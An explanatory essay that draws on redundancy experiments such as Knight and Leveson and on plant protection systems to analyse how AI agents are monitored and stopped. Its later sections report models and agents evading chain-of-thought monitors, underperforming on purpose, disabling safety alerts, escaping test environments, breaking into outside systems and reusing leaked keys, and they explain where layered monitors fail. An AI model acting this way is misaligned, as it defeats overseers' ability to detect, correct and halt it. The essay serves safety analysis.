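Knight and Leveson tested the assumption of independence in an experiment published in 1986 as *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities worked separately to write 27 programs from the same specification. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. A program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Each program was given a different set of tests because a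 common set could have filtered out shared faults, according to *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a Shape of Code post on a recent repetition of the experiment with AI coding agents.

The researchers then ran every program on the same million inputs and compared the answers with those of a reference program. Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of the inputs. But on 1,255 inputs, two or more programs failed.

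| Programs that failed on the same input | Number of inputs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

To test for independence, they calculated how many joint failures chance alone would produce. Let *pᵢ* be the fraction of inputs on which program *i* failed. If the failures are independent, the probability that no program fails on an input is the product of all the terms (1 − *pᵢ*). The probability that exactly one fails is that product multiplied by the sum of *pᵢ*/(1 − *pᵢ*). Subtracting both from one leaves the probability that at least two fail.

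If failures were independent, the measured failure rates would predict about 126 joint failures in a million inputs, with a standard deviation of about 11. The observed number was 1,255, about 100 standard deviations higher. A difference of 2.33 standard deviations would have been enough to reject independence at the 99 per cent level.

Some of the shared failures came from reasonable but wrong shortcuts that programmers could take without copying one another. Several compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. This makes no difference in exact arithmetic, but an angle of 0.001 radians has a cosine of 0.9999995, which a comparison of limited precision may treat as equal to 1, the cosine of zero.

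Even programmers who make different mistakes can produce programs that fail together, if some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1 per cent of inputs are hard, and each program fails on a tenth of those and never on the rest. Each program then fails once in 1,000 inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together once in a million inputs. Instead they fail together once in 10,000, because both fail only on the hard inputs.

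### The argument over the result

Algirdas Avižienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, who had developed N-version programming, and several of his former students criticised the experiment. They thought 200 tests were too few for serious software, students working on a small problem did not represent industrial teams, and the experiment lacked the development rules the method requires.

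Knight and Leveson replied that the programs were already very reliable and that Avižienis's group had also used students. They had rejected independence only for one problem and had not concluded that N-version programming was useless. More testing would have removed some of the shared faults, but it would also have made each program fail less often, lowering the number of joint failures expected by chance as well as the number observed. The critics' objections limit how far the figures apply to industry, but they don't justify assuming independence.

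The published counts also show how much diversity helped. On average, a single program failed on about 700 inputs in a million. Suppose three randomly chosen programs vote, and the system fails whenever at least two of them fail on the same input. It would then fail on about 37 inputs in a million, which is 19 times better than a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the rate would have been about one in a million, or more than 600 times better. A designer who assumed independence and multiplied the failure rates would still have been right to install three programs, but would have underestimated the risk by a factor of more than 30.

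### PODS: when the specification is the common cause

In the same period, a European project tried diverse programs on reactor protection, which is closer to process control than the missile problem was. *PODS*, by Bishop, Esp and colleagues, reviews the Project on Diverse Software, in which the British electricity and atomic energy authorities worked with research institutes in Norway and Finland. A team in each country wrote a simple reactor trip program. The engineers then tested the programs back to back, giving all three the same inputs and investigating every disagreement.

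The programmers were experienced and quality control was good, and the tests found no mistakes in design or coding. All seven faults came from gaps and ambiguities in the specification. Five affected only one program, because the other teams had read the text differently, and two affected a pair of programs. Diversity therefore helped where the specification was ambiguous. A specification that was clearly and consistently wrong would have misled all three teams, and their programs would have agreed.

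Another experiment, at the nuclear research centre in Karlsruhe, shows why most of the faults left after testing can be specification faults. Of the 104 faults found in its three programs, only 12 came from the specification, but these made up 10 of the 18 that remained after acceptance testing. Ordinary testing compares a program with what its author believes it should do, so it removes coding mistakes much faster than misunderstandings.

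In *PODS revisited* (1988), Bishop and Pullen re-examined the faults to see when each one caused a failure. Their results cast doubt on the common assumption that a program has a constant probability of failure. A program that stores earlier readings may fail only after a particular sequence of events, and then fail repeatedly while the condition lasts. A trip program could therefore pass tests on millions of separate random readings and still fail during one slow change in temperature. The engineers at Darlington tested random sequences for the same reason.

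PODS was closer to industrial practice than the missile experiment, but it had only three programs, too few for a strong statistical test. Both experiments showed that using separate teams removes some shared faults but leaves others.

### Triton: a common cause with a purpose

Nobody intended the protection to fail in the cases above, but in 2017 intruders deliberately installed malicious software, now called Triton, on the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) attributes the attack to a Russian state research institute. Dark Reading's *Indictment Against Russian National Offers Glimpse Into Methodical Targeting of Energy Firm* reports that the attack triggered two emergency shutdowns and that American prosecutors charged a Russian national. The charges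 have not been tested at trial.

Those shutdowns were in the safe direction, but they offer limited reassurance. The intruders apparently did not want them, and a more careful intruder might have disabled the protection without causing a shutdown. Staff who find no broken part after an unexplained shutdown may also restart the plant with the cause still in place, as Salem's staff did.

If an intruder can reach both systems, multiplying the demand rate by the probability of failure on demand gives the wrong accident rate, as it did for the shared thermometer. The intruder can disable the trip first and then overheat the vessel, so the risk depends on the chance that someone tries and succeeds, which records of instrument failures do not include.

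Voting among identical controllers hardly helps against an intruder, because an attack that works on one will probably work on all three. Frequent tests are also less useful than they are against random faults, since an intruder can wait until a test is over. The important separation is between the protection system and anyone who could change it from outside. A relay has no program to alter, but a programmable trip does, so the plant can keep the means of reprogramming it off the network and require a person at the cabinet before the controller accepts a change. The one-way links of earlier decades had a similar effect, although their designers were thinking of electrical faults and corrupted data.

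### Evidence from accidents and from experiments

An accident report can prove that a failure is possible. After the Tyler accidents, AECL could no longer believe that its software would not select a dangerous combination. Reports also cover causes that nobody would think to include in an experiment, such as an equipment list that omits the breakers or an operator who distrusts an alarm panel.

These cases are much weaker evidence of how often such failures happen. The failure at Salem on 22 February would have gone unrecorded if the breakers had worked three days later. Nobody knows how many similar failures a quick operator or a blown fuse has hidden elsewhere, so the known cases cannot give a failure rate. The evidence may also be damaged or incomplete, as with the lubricated latches. Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that no official body investigated the Therac-25 accidents, and that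 only partial information exists on how AECL developed and managed the software.

Experiments can provide a failure rate because the researchers know how many tests they ran and can count near misses as well as failures. They can also isolate one cause. The 27 programs ran on the same inputs, with no worn parts or hurried operators, so their joint failures must have come from the programs themselves. But the figures apply only to one specification and one group of programmers, and software experiments can't measure mechanical causes such as poor lubrication.

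An experiment can also refute independence far more easily than it can establish it. A million tests were enough to find 1,255 joint failures. But suppose two much better programs each fail on one demand in 100,000. If they are independent, they fail together on one demand in ten billion. To support that figure with 95 per cent confidence, engineers would need about 30 billion tests without a joint failure. The tests would also have to represent real demands, including the sequences that concerned Bishop and Pullen.

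Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, concluded that statistical testing cannot measure reliability at the levels that life-critical software needs, whether a system uses one program or several. Testing each program to a modest level and multiplying the results does not avoid the problem, because the multiplication assumes that the programs fail independently, which engineers would still have to prove.

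## Separating a monitor from the AI system it watches

Neither testing nor a second program of the same kind can prove that complicated software is reliable enough to run a dangerous process. One answer is to pair the software with a second channel so simple that engineers can reasonably hope it has no faults. This idea connects the plant systems of the 1980s with the monitors that developers now put on AI systems, which learn their behaviour from examples instead of following programmed rules.

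### A simple controller in reserve

In the 1990s Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute developed the Simplex architecture. It has two controllers and a decision unit. The complex controller normally runs the process. The simple controller performs less well, but engineers have verified that it keeps the process safe. The decision unit measures the process and switches control to the simple controller before the process reaches a state from which that controller could not recover.

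Suppose a plant puts a new program in charge of the steam-heated vessel and keeps an old, well-understood controller in reserve. The vessel must not pass 150 °C. After the old controller closes the steam valve, heat left in the metal can warm the batch by another 8 °C, so the old controller has to take over by 142 °C. If the decision unit checks the temperature only once a minute, and the batch can heat by 3 °C a minute, the changeover has to come at 139 °C. Checking less often would lower the changeover temperature further, so the new program could operate only over a smaller temperature range.

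Simplex lets production continue under the simpler controller, whereas a trip would have stopped the batch. Sha later gave the Boeing 777 as an example of the principle. Its normal flight controller uses control laws written for that aircraft, and its backup uses laws based on the older 747's.

The decision unit needs a few measurements of the process and a proof that the simple controller can recover from the states those measurements describe. It needs no information about how the complex program works. Engineers can supply the measurements and the proof for a vessel or an aircraft, but they have no comparable measurements for an AI system that writes software, and no simple program could take over its work.

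### A monitor that might be perfect

In 2012 Bev Littlewood of City University London and John Rushby of the Californian research institute SRI International published a way to calculate the benefit of a simple second channel. Either channel can make the process safe, so an accident can happen only if both fail. The complex channel fails on a fraction *p* of demands. The simple channel may be perfect, meaning that it will never fail, and *q* is the probability that it is not.

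If the simple channel is perfect, the pair cannot fail. If it is imperfect, assume the worst, that it fails on every demand on which the complex channel fails. The pair then fails on a fraction *p* of demands. Since this case has probability *q*,

probability that both fail ≤ *p* × *q*.

The argument assumes only that the complex channel is equally likely to fail on a demand whether or not the simple channel is perfect, not that the two channels fail independently. This assumption is usually reasonable, because perfection is a property of the simple channel's design and doesn't vary from one demand to the next.

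In this example, a complex channel fails on one demand in 1,000. The table compares three things the engineers might know about the monitor beside it.

| What the engineers know about the monitor | How often both fail, at worst |
|---|---|
| It has a 99 per cent chance of being perfect | 1 demand in 100,000 |
| The same, but with a 1-in-10,000 chance that one mistake defeats both channels | 1 demand in about 9,000 |
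| It fails on 1 demand in 100, perhaps the same demands as the complex channel | 1 demand in 1,000 |

If there is a one-in-a-hundred chance that the monitor is imperfect, adding it still makes the system 100 times safer. A measured failure rate of one in a hundred doesn't guarantee any improvement, because the monitor may fail every time the complex channel does. The shared mistake in the middle row might be an error in the specification that engineers used to build both channels. Even a very small chance of such a shared mistake accounts for most of the remaining risk, as common causes did in the earlier calculations.

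A monitor that is itself a neural network does not meet the assumption. A training program adjusts the network's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, until it performs well on examples. Its developers can measure how often it errs, but on a difficult task the rate is above zero, so they know the monitor is imperfect. That makes *q* equal to one and the bound equal to *p*. The monitor may still catch most failures, but engineers would have to test the two systems together, on demands like the real ones, to claim that benefit.

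### Guards that need no trust in the AI

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, explain how confidence that a system has no dangerous faults can greatly reduce the testing it needs. If a system runs for some number of hours without failing, and nothing else is known about it, it has about an even chance of running as long again. Engineers would therefore need about 115,000 years of testing to support the rate expected of airliners, one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. If they have other good reasons to be 95 per cent confident that the system has no dangerous faults, the same test makes it likely that the system will run ten times as long without failure. They could then test for 10,000 hours to cover the 100,000 hours that a new fleet might fly in its first year, and use that year's experience to support the next.

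The other reasons come from a near-complete understanding of how the system works. Bloomfield and Rushby consider such an understanding infeasible for machine learning, so an AI component may not qualify for the tenfold credit. They therefore prefer to trust the AI as little as possible and put guards around it, an approach they call the dependability perspective. A guard may itself use AI if a simpler guard watches it, and the last guard is ordinary software that engineers can verify. The alternative approach is to gather evidence that the AI itself is trustworthy, and they expect real systems to use some of both.

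Guards can be hard to keep free of machine learning. A guard on a self-driving car, for example, usually needs it to locate other vehicles. Proposed remedies include using diverse sensors and limiting the conditions in which the car may drive. These reduce the need to trust the learned part of the guard but do not eliminate it.

A second paper, *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024), points out that a protection system in a nuclear plant avoids this difficulty by enforcing limits on pressure, temperature and flow instead of sensing the core in detail. The paper also warns against relying on good code alone. It attributes all failures of modern aircraft to safety requirements that missed a hazard, and none to software that departed from its requirements. In the two fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, the requirements had not dealt with a fault in a single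 sensor.

Bloomfield and Rushby reviewed the safety frameworks that companies and governments had written for AI by late 2024 and found no mention of guards or diverse architectures. The frameworks relied on testing a model and then adjusting it, which Bloomfield and Rushby compared to "the fox guarding the henhouse". They made an exception for a research proposal called Guaranteed Safe AI, in which a verifier checks the system against a formal specification, but thought it covered only three of the eight steps of critical-systems engineering.

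Nuclear regulators reached similar conclusions about AI. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), a joint paper by Canada's CNSC, Britain's ONR and the US NRC, advises using the simplest possible technology alongside AI so that unforeseen failures do no harm. If conventional equipment keeps the AI's outputs within a safe range, the plant can rely on that equipment and needs less confidence in the AI. The regulators expect diversity, redundancy and separation to remain useful.

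The regulators classify uses of AI by how serious a failure would be and whether anyone can check an output before the plant acts on it. Where a failure would be serious and there is no time to check, either the AI has to work properly or a more robust system has to limit the damage. They state that no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component, and that testing alone gives no significant assurance for most AI systems. An engineer therefore has no figure for *p* or *q*, and has to rely on the equipment around the AI to keep the plant safe.

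AI can also place demands on the protection system without touching it. In the regulators' example, an AI system recommends less maintenance on a turbine. The turbine then trips more often, and each trip may lead to a reactor trip. The regulators also warn that staff may stop checking a system that usually works. Their paper is neither a requirement nor official guidance, and they note that experience with AI in nuclear safety is limited.

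### How OpenAI monitors its models

Developers now run large language models, AI systems trained on enormous amounts of text, as agents. An agent carries out a task in many steps by running programs, opening files or sending requests over a network. It usually also writes out its reasoning in ordinary language as it works, which developers call its chain of thought. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, monitors both this reasoning and the agent's actions.

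OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that behaved in unwanted ways during limited internal use. No test before deployment had shown this behavior. OpenAI paused access and, before restoring it, added monitoring that checks whole sequences of actions. A command may look harmless on its own even when the sequence containing it is harmful.

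By September the monitoring was much broader. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model GPT-6 Astra, states that the company monitors Astra's full record of reasoning and actions in internal use. For outside customers, it monitors all work in which Astra uses tools. In October, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) set out the company's internal system. "Misalignment" here means behaviour the developer did not intend, such as deception or unauthorised access. Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news report, describes four layers in this system.

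| Layer | What does the checking | What it examines |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Activation probes, which are small classifiers | Patterns in the numbers the model computes internally |
| 1 | A reviewer model | The agent's recent conversation, reasoning and use of tools |
| 2 | An investigating agent | The agent's whole history; it can also run code in isolation |
| 3 | Automated investigation of sensitive work | The transcript, compared with network logs and other records |

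The probes need little computing power, so they can check a lot of activity, and OpenAI sets them to catch as much as possible even if that means false alarms. The later layers need more computing power and examine only the activity that reaches them. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* adds that activity from the most advanced training runs, and from internal use of OpenAI's programming agent Codex, skips the probes and goes straight to the reviewer model.

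The four layers mostly work in series rather than as backups for one another. A case reaches a person only if every layer passes it on, as in a voting system where all the channels must agree. This arrangement sharply reduces false alarms but misses more real cases. If three layers each pass on 95 per cent of the real cases they receive, about 86 per cent reach a person, which is worse than any one of the layers alone.

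OpenAI partly makes up for this by sending a random 5 per cent of the activity that the probes do not flag to the reviewer model. If the probes consistently miss some kind of misbehaviour that the reviewer would recognise, each instance has a 5 per cent chance of being sampled. The chance that at least one has been sampled exceeds 50 per cent after 14 instances and 95 per cent after 59. Sampling is therefore a good way to discover a persistent weakness in the probes, but it offers little protection against a rare and serious act.

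The response is also much slower than a trip. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI aimed to alert staff within 30 minutes of a concern. For a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff then had 30 minutes to establish that the alarm was false, and were expected to pause the activity if they could not. The whole sequence could take an hour, whereas a Darlington trip computer repeated its checks many times a second. OpenAI's arrangement is closer to an alarm with an operator, although the rule on pausing resembles a fail-safe circuit because staff are expected to stop the activity when in doubt. According to Help Net Security, the monitoring adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computing power being monitored.

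OpenAI reports two measurements of how quickly its new monitors detect an escape. When it replayed records of the July 2026 incident in which its agents broke into systems of the AI company Hugging Face, the monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their test environment and more than 30 hours before the break-in. Diario TI notes that nobody outside the company has published a validation of this test. In September, the monitors detected a real escape during training within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. The September detection is better evidence because nobody had adjusted the monitors to that event in advance, but it is a single case.

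People cannot do this work unaided. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that investigators who later examined the agents' records had about 1,300 transcripts to go through, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. The investigators spent roughly $400,000 on AI services to analyse the transcripts, and afterwards were unsure how far to trust the AI's reading.

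### What the written reasoning is worth

A model's written reasoning is unusually informative. If a model writes that it intends to cheat on a test, a monitor can catch the attempt before any action reveals it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) uses "monitorability" to mean how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model is less monitorable if it leaves its intention out of its written reasoning.

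OpenAI reports that this property has declined. It found that GPT-6 Astra was better able to control its written reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to include incriminating information. The website Forkast reports that a measure of this control rose from 16.1 per cent to 60.9 per cent. In tests where researchers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could underperform on purpose without being caught, and it sometimes evaded the company's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. The researchers found no sign that it hid messages inside innocent-looking text, and took this to suggest that evasion might be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

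Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses recurrent depth, a method in which some reasoning steps are not expressed in natural language. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues objected that the first news report had caused undue alarm, and said that the company had limited its use of the method. Even with limited use, a monitor can check only the reasoning that the model writes down.

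The trend continued with GPT-6.2 Astra. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the commentator thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that the model is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests. He expects that monitoring a model's reasoning will soon be of little use in the cases that matter most, but he accepts that monitors which also check actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

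None of these sources applies the old plant rules one by one to monitors like OpenAI's. The comparisons in the following pages are inferences from the engineering record and OpenAI's descriptions.

### Equipment the model can reach

A monitor that relies on an AI model's written reasoning has its own logic but not its own sensor, because its main measurement comes from the system it watches. This repeats the mistake of the shared thermometer. The same change that makes the model behave badly may also make its written reasoning misleading, which would hide the need for the monitor to act.

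Some of OpenAI's other measurements are more independent. Network equipment records a connection whether or not it appears in the agent's transcript. Comparing transcripts with network logs is like checking one thermometer against another of a different make, and a disagreement is informative. But OpenAI applies this check to only some work, and usually only after the earlier layers have passed a case on. A plant designer would want the independent measurement to be able to raise the alarm by itself.

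The activation probes fall in between. They read numbers inside the model rather than its description of its reasoning, so they can still work when that description leaves something out. But they depend on the model's internal workings, which change with every round of training, so they need recalibration, as a gauge would if the plant around it were rebuilt every few months.

Separation also covers who can alter the monitor. A steam controller cannot rewire the relay that monitors it, but an agent that writes code may have access to the monitor's files. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents weakened and turned off monitoring alerts during two coding tasks. The plants' rule of separation applies here with little change. The agent's account should have no permission to edit the monitor, its settings or its records,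 and a different group of people should control the permissions.

### Information in one direction

Summers's rule was that control may read from protection but never write to it. With an AI system, most information flows the other way, because the monitor has to receive a record of everything the model does. A one-way link prevents the model from changing the monitor's program, but it does not guarantee that the record is true or harmless. In the reactor with a shared detector, the isolation device passed on a wrong reading as a valid signal.

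Text makes this problem worse. A trip takes one number as input, and the only risk is that the number is wrong. A reviewer model reads long passages of text, and language models respond to instructions, so a passage in the record might change how the reviewer judges the rest. Plant engineers solved the problem by letting only a few values with known ranges cross the boundary. A developer can do the same for some checks, such as a count of network connections, but this discards most of what makes a transcript useful.

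Records also need protection after they arrive. At Salem, the printout that showed the first failure was useful days later because nothing had altered it. In guidelines published on 29 September 2026, OpenAI recommends storing agents' transcripts where nobody can change them, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

The same guidelines address a return path that plants do not have. Developers train a model by scoring its attempts at a task, which makes high-scoring behaviour more common. If the automated graders receive the model's written reasoning and mark down bad intentions, the model may learn to stop writing them down, whether or not its behaviour improves. OpenAI therefore recommends that graders not receive the reasoning. Unlike a thermometer reading, a model's written reasoning can become less accurate because someone acts on it. The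 one-way rule thus has to cover training as well as operation, which means developers have to give up using the signal to correct the model directly.

### Reviewers that make the same mistakes

OpenAI's layers use diverse measurements, drawn from internal numbers, written text, actions and network records. The systems that interpret those measurements are less diverse, because much of the checking is done by language models, which tend to learn from similar text by similar methods.

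*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect in more than 350 models, using questions from two public leaderboards and a job-application screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. On a question with four options, two models that chose among the wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture had more similar errors. But the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different developers and had different architectures.

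Buying the reviewer from another company therefore protects less than it appears to. Goel, Strüber, Auzina and colleagues found a related problem in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). Language models that graded other models gave higher scores to those whose mistakes resembled their own.

These experiments measured errors on questions with known answers, not failures to notice harmful actions, so their figures cannot be used directly to calculate how often a monitor would miss such actions. A made-up example shows how much correlated errors can matter. Suppose a fifth of harmful actions are hard to recognise, and each reviewer misses half of those and none of the rest. Each reviewer then misses 10 per cent overall, two together miss 5 per cent, and three miss 2.5 per cent. If their errors were independent, two would miss 1 per cent and three would miss 0.1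 per cent.

As with Knight and Leveson's programs, a second reviewer is worth having, but a developer should measure how often both reviewers miss the same planted case instead of multiplying their separate miss rates. Adding different kinds of measurement is likely to help more than adding reviewers of the same transcript. PODS also gives reason for caution about shared instructions, because if every reviewer works from the same written description of unacceptable behaviour, an omission in it affects them all.

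### What can still be small

Every reviewer model far exceeds the size limit that Adams and Svoboda proposed for identical programs. Even the Darlington trip programs, which took dozens of people to inspect, were far smaller. An inspector also could not compare a model's weights with a table of requirements, because the weights are not instructions.

An activation probe is far smaller, and its last step may be a simple comparison of a number with a threshold. But as with the Arkansas calculators, a very long calculation produces that number. The Arkansas engineers at least knew what their number was supposed to represent, whereas probe developers establish by experiment that a pattern tends to accompany bad behaviour. Diario TI reports that OpenAI is still evaluating whether its probes detect unfamiliar kinds of bad behaviour.

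Some checks on an AI system can be as simple as a relay. They test a yes-or-no condition, such as whether a computer cluster has any connection to the internet or whether a program has permission to write to a certain disk, and don't require judging what the model intends. OpenAI now considers it responsible to train its most advanced models with no live internet access, and enforces this with barriers at several levels of its network. Real barriers still involve a lot of software, as the September escape showed, but engineers can at least state exactly what a barrier must do.

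Simple checks cover only the hazards that simple measurements can detect. No threshold separates a helpful change to a program from subtle sabotage, so the monitor has to interpret the change before judging it, just as the monitor for Bloomfield and Rushby's self-driving car has to interpret the situation on the road. AI developers can still divide the work as the plants did. Checks that engineers can verify should provide as much of the protection as possible, and reviewer models should handle the rest, but no one should treat those models as proven.

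### Testing the monitor

The nearest equivalent of a proof test is to give a monitor a record of known misbehaviour and see whether it raises an alert. OpenAI groups this work under headings that include recorded incidents, simulated attacks and audits of current activity. The rule about testing the whole chain also applies, because a test of the reviewer model alone would not reveal a transcript that never arrives or an alert that reaches nobody. OpenAI had no such monitoring running in the evaluations where the July incident began, and no test of the reviewer's accuracy would have revealed that.

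Outsiders can find faults in a monitor that its owners have missed. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, found several vulnerabilities in the monitoring system and had not verified OpenAI's repairs.

If a monitor catches all of 300 test cases, its developers can be about 95 per cent confident that it misses fewer than one in a hundred, but only of cases like those in the test. A thermometer has to detect only one danger, a temperature that is too high, whereas an agent can do harm in ways that nobody has written a test for, as in the long-running tasks of July.

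Test results also stay valid for longer in a plant than they do for an AI monitor. Technicians who test a relay every quarter can pool years of results because the relay and the hazard stay the same. AI developers replace their models every few months, and each new model may write its reasoning differently or take actions that earlier models did not. Under a rule as strict as the one that froze the Darlington software, a developer would have to retest the monitor for each new model, even if the monitor had not changed.

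Recorded cases at least cannot react to being part of a test, as a live model might. According to thezvi, OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being evaluated. GPT-6.2 Astra may therefore behave differently in a staged test than in ordinary use.

### A process that can model its monitor

All the plant rules assume that the process does not adapt to the monitor. A stuck thermometer does not make a batch of chemicals overheat, but a capable AI system may have information about how its monitor works and act differently because of it. If so, the comparison with a steam-heated vessel fails on the most important point, and the intruder in the petrochemical plant is a better comparison.

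As with that intruder, engineers cannot calculate the accident rate by multiplying the demand rate by the probability of failure on demand. A system that acts only where the monitor is weak makes it fail on most of the demands that matter, even if the monitor passes nearly every routine test. Littlewood and Rushby's bound also assumes that the complex channel fails at the same rate whether or not the simple channel is perfect. If the complex system can find and exploit the simple one's flaws, then at worst it fails whenever such flaws exist, and the bound rises from *p* × *q* to *q*, or from one in 100,000 to one in 100 in the earlier example. A perfect monitor would still work because it has no flaws to exploit.

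It is uncertain how far this describes present systems. Most of OpenAI's evidence of evasion comes from tests in which researchers told the model to evade, so it shows that the model can evade, not that it tends to. OpenAI also reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. That may well reflect better behaviour, but a model that writes down less incriminating reasoning could also attract fewer flags without behaving better, so the lower count needs to be read together with the evidence of evasion. A developer planning for the next model has good reason to give more weight to the ability to evade, since it has grown with each recent release.

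The objection applies to some rules more than others. Failure rates, random sampling and any measurement the system produces itself lose much of their meaning when the system can choose when to act. Barriers, permissions and unalterable records depend less on the system's cooperation, which is why designers of secure computers, who have always assumed an intelligent opponent, also use them.

Such barriers also need a different kind of proof test, in which someone seriously tries to get through. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to reach the live internet from inside the sealed training systems. This is more demanding than running a list of known attacks, but a failed attempt is hard to interpret. Astra could underperform in evaluations without being detected, so the barrier may be sound, or the model testing it may have held back.

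## What a safe state can mean for an AI system

When a monitor finds an AI agent misbehaving, something still has to stop the agent. Closing one valve was enough to make the steam-heated vessel safe, because all the danger was inside it. An agent's work is spread across files, accounts and messages on many computers, and most of these continue to have effects after the agent stops. To find a safe state for an agent, a designer has to work out what those effects will be.

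### Five ways to stop an agent

An AI model is a file of weights. An agent is a running copy of the model with its own task, memory and permissions, and a developer may run thousands at once. "Shutting down the AI" can therefore mean at least five things.

| Action | What it stops | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing one step | A single command, before it runs | An agent that may try another route, and everything it did earlier |
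| Pausing one agent | The agent's next steps | Programs it started, messages it sent, work left half done |
| Revoking its access | Its use of particular systems | Copied passwords, accounts it created, changes it already made |
| Stopping all copies | Every known agent that runs on the model | Copies missing from the list, and notes that other models can use |
| Halting training | Further changes to the weights | Saved versions of the model that still run |

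A refusal is the mildest of these and leaves the least to clean up, because the command never runs. OpenAI's Codex has a mode in which a second model reviews risky commands and either blocks them or asks the user. But the agent keeps running after a refusal. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes an agent that tried to reach the internet during the July 2026 incident. Network controls refused the connection, and the agent then got out by another route. Repeated refusals are therefore a good reason to pause an agent.

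A pause stops an agent but not the processes it has started. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that some of the July agents had set up small programs that would send information to other agents after their own runs ended.

The owner of a threatened system can revoke an agent's access without the developer's help. This can fail if the agent has copied a password or the key that generates new ones. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found keys that earlier agents had left in shared storage and used them to regain administrator access to one of OpenAI's systems. Cancelling the earlier agents' passwords would not have prevented this.

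To stop all copies, a developer needs a complete list of them. Even after every copy has stopped, the work may continue if agents have left notes. METR describes one agent that passed its research to a newer agent with the same task and a larger computing budget. Stopping the first agent after that would not have ended the project.

Halting training is the closest equivalent to closing the steam valve. Weights on a disk do nothing by themselves, and they need no cooling, unlike a reactor core after a scram. But a halt does not affect saved versions that are already in use or undo what training has reinforced. OpenAI found that forbidden probing of computer systems became more common during one of the training runs behind the main July model, and that training had sometimes rewarded it. The latest saved version would probably still have that tendency, so restarting from an earlier one may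 be safer.

### An agent stopped halfway through a migration

Suppose a company closes its website for the evening while an agent moves a million customer accounts from an old database to a new one. Each minute, the agent copies a batch of 10,000 accounts and then deletes the originals. After 60 minutes, a monitor raises an alarm.

If the company stops the agent immediately, 600,000 accounts will be in the new database and 400,000 in the old one, and the website can't reopen properly with either. Finishing the job would take another 40 minutes, while moving everything back at the same speed would take 60. Based on time alone, finishing is better once more than half the accounts have moved.

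The best response also depends on the reason for the alarm:

- If the agent tried to open an unrelated payroll file, the migration itself may be sound. The company can remove the agent and finish the job by other means.
- If the agent is damaging the accounts as it copies them, finishing would spoil another 400,000. Moving the accounts back would return damaged copies to the old database, because the originals are gone. The company has to restore them from a backup.
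- If the agent is also sending the accounts to an outside address, every minute exposes another 10,000 customers. The company should stop it immediately and accept a longer closure.

Margetts's batch reactor also needed different shutdowns in different phases, but its trip did not have to identify the fault. With an AI system, the monitor or a person has to determine both how far the job has gone and what is wrong with it.

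The company can avoid most of this difficulty by having the agent copy all the accounts and leave the originals alone until someone has checked the copies and the website has run on the new database for a week. An immediate stop during the first 100 minutes would then only delay the job, because the old database would still be complete. The delicate step would be the switch between databases, which might take a few seconds.

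Databases also have an equivalent of the spring-closed valve, the transaction, which groups several changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. If the connection breaks partway through, the database discards the incomplete group. An agent that makes each batch of changes a single transaction will therefore leave only complete batches behind if it stops suddenly.

Rolling back a transaction can't unsend a message, however. If the agent has already emailed 600,000 customers a link to the new system, moving their accounts back makes those links wrong. The company can only send a correction, which is what Leveson called forward recovery.

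Something other than the suspected agent should also carry out the recovery. A short program that engineers have already tested can finish or reverse the migration, much as the simple controller takes over in the Simplex architecture. The program needs its own password, or revoking the agent's access will block the recovery too.

Engineers can write a reversing program for a migration because they know the steps in advance. An agent with a vague instruction to "tidy up the servers" chooses its steps as it goes, so nobody can write such a program beforehand. A developer can still require a person's approval before any step that is hard to reverse, such as deleting records, sending messages or making payments.

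### A legal duty to halt safely

*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act uses the engineers' term. It requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk AI system while it is in use, and to intervene in its operation or interrupt it with a stop button or similar means that "allows the system to come to a halt in a safe state".

That wording requires more than an off switch. Pressing a button to stop the migrating agent after 60 minutes would halt it but leave the company with two incomplete databases. The article also requires that overseers be able to override or reverse the system's output, which is closer to what the company needs.

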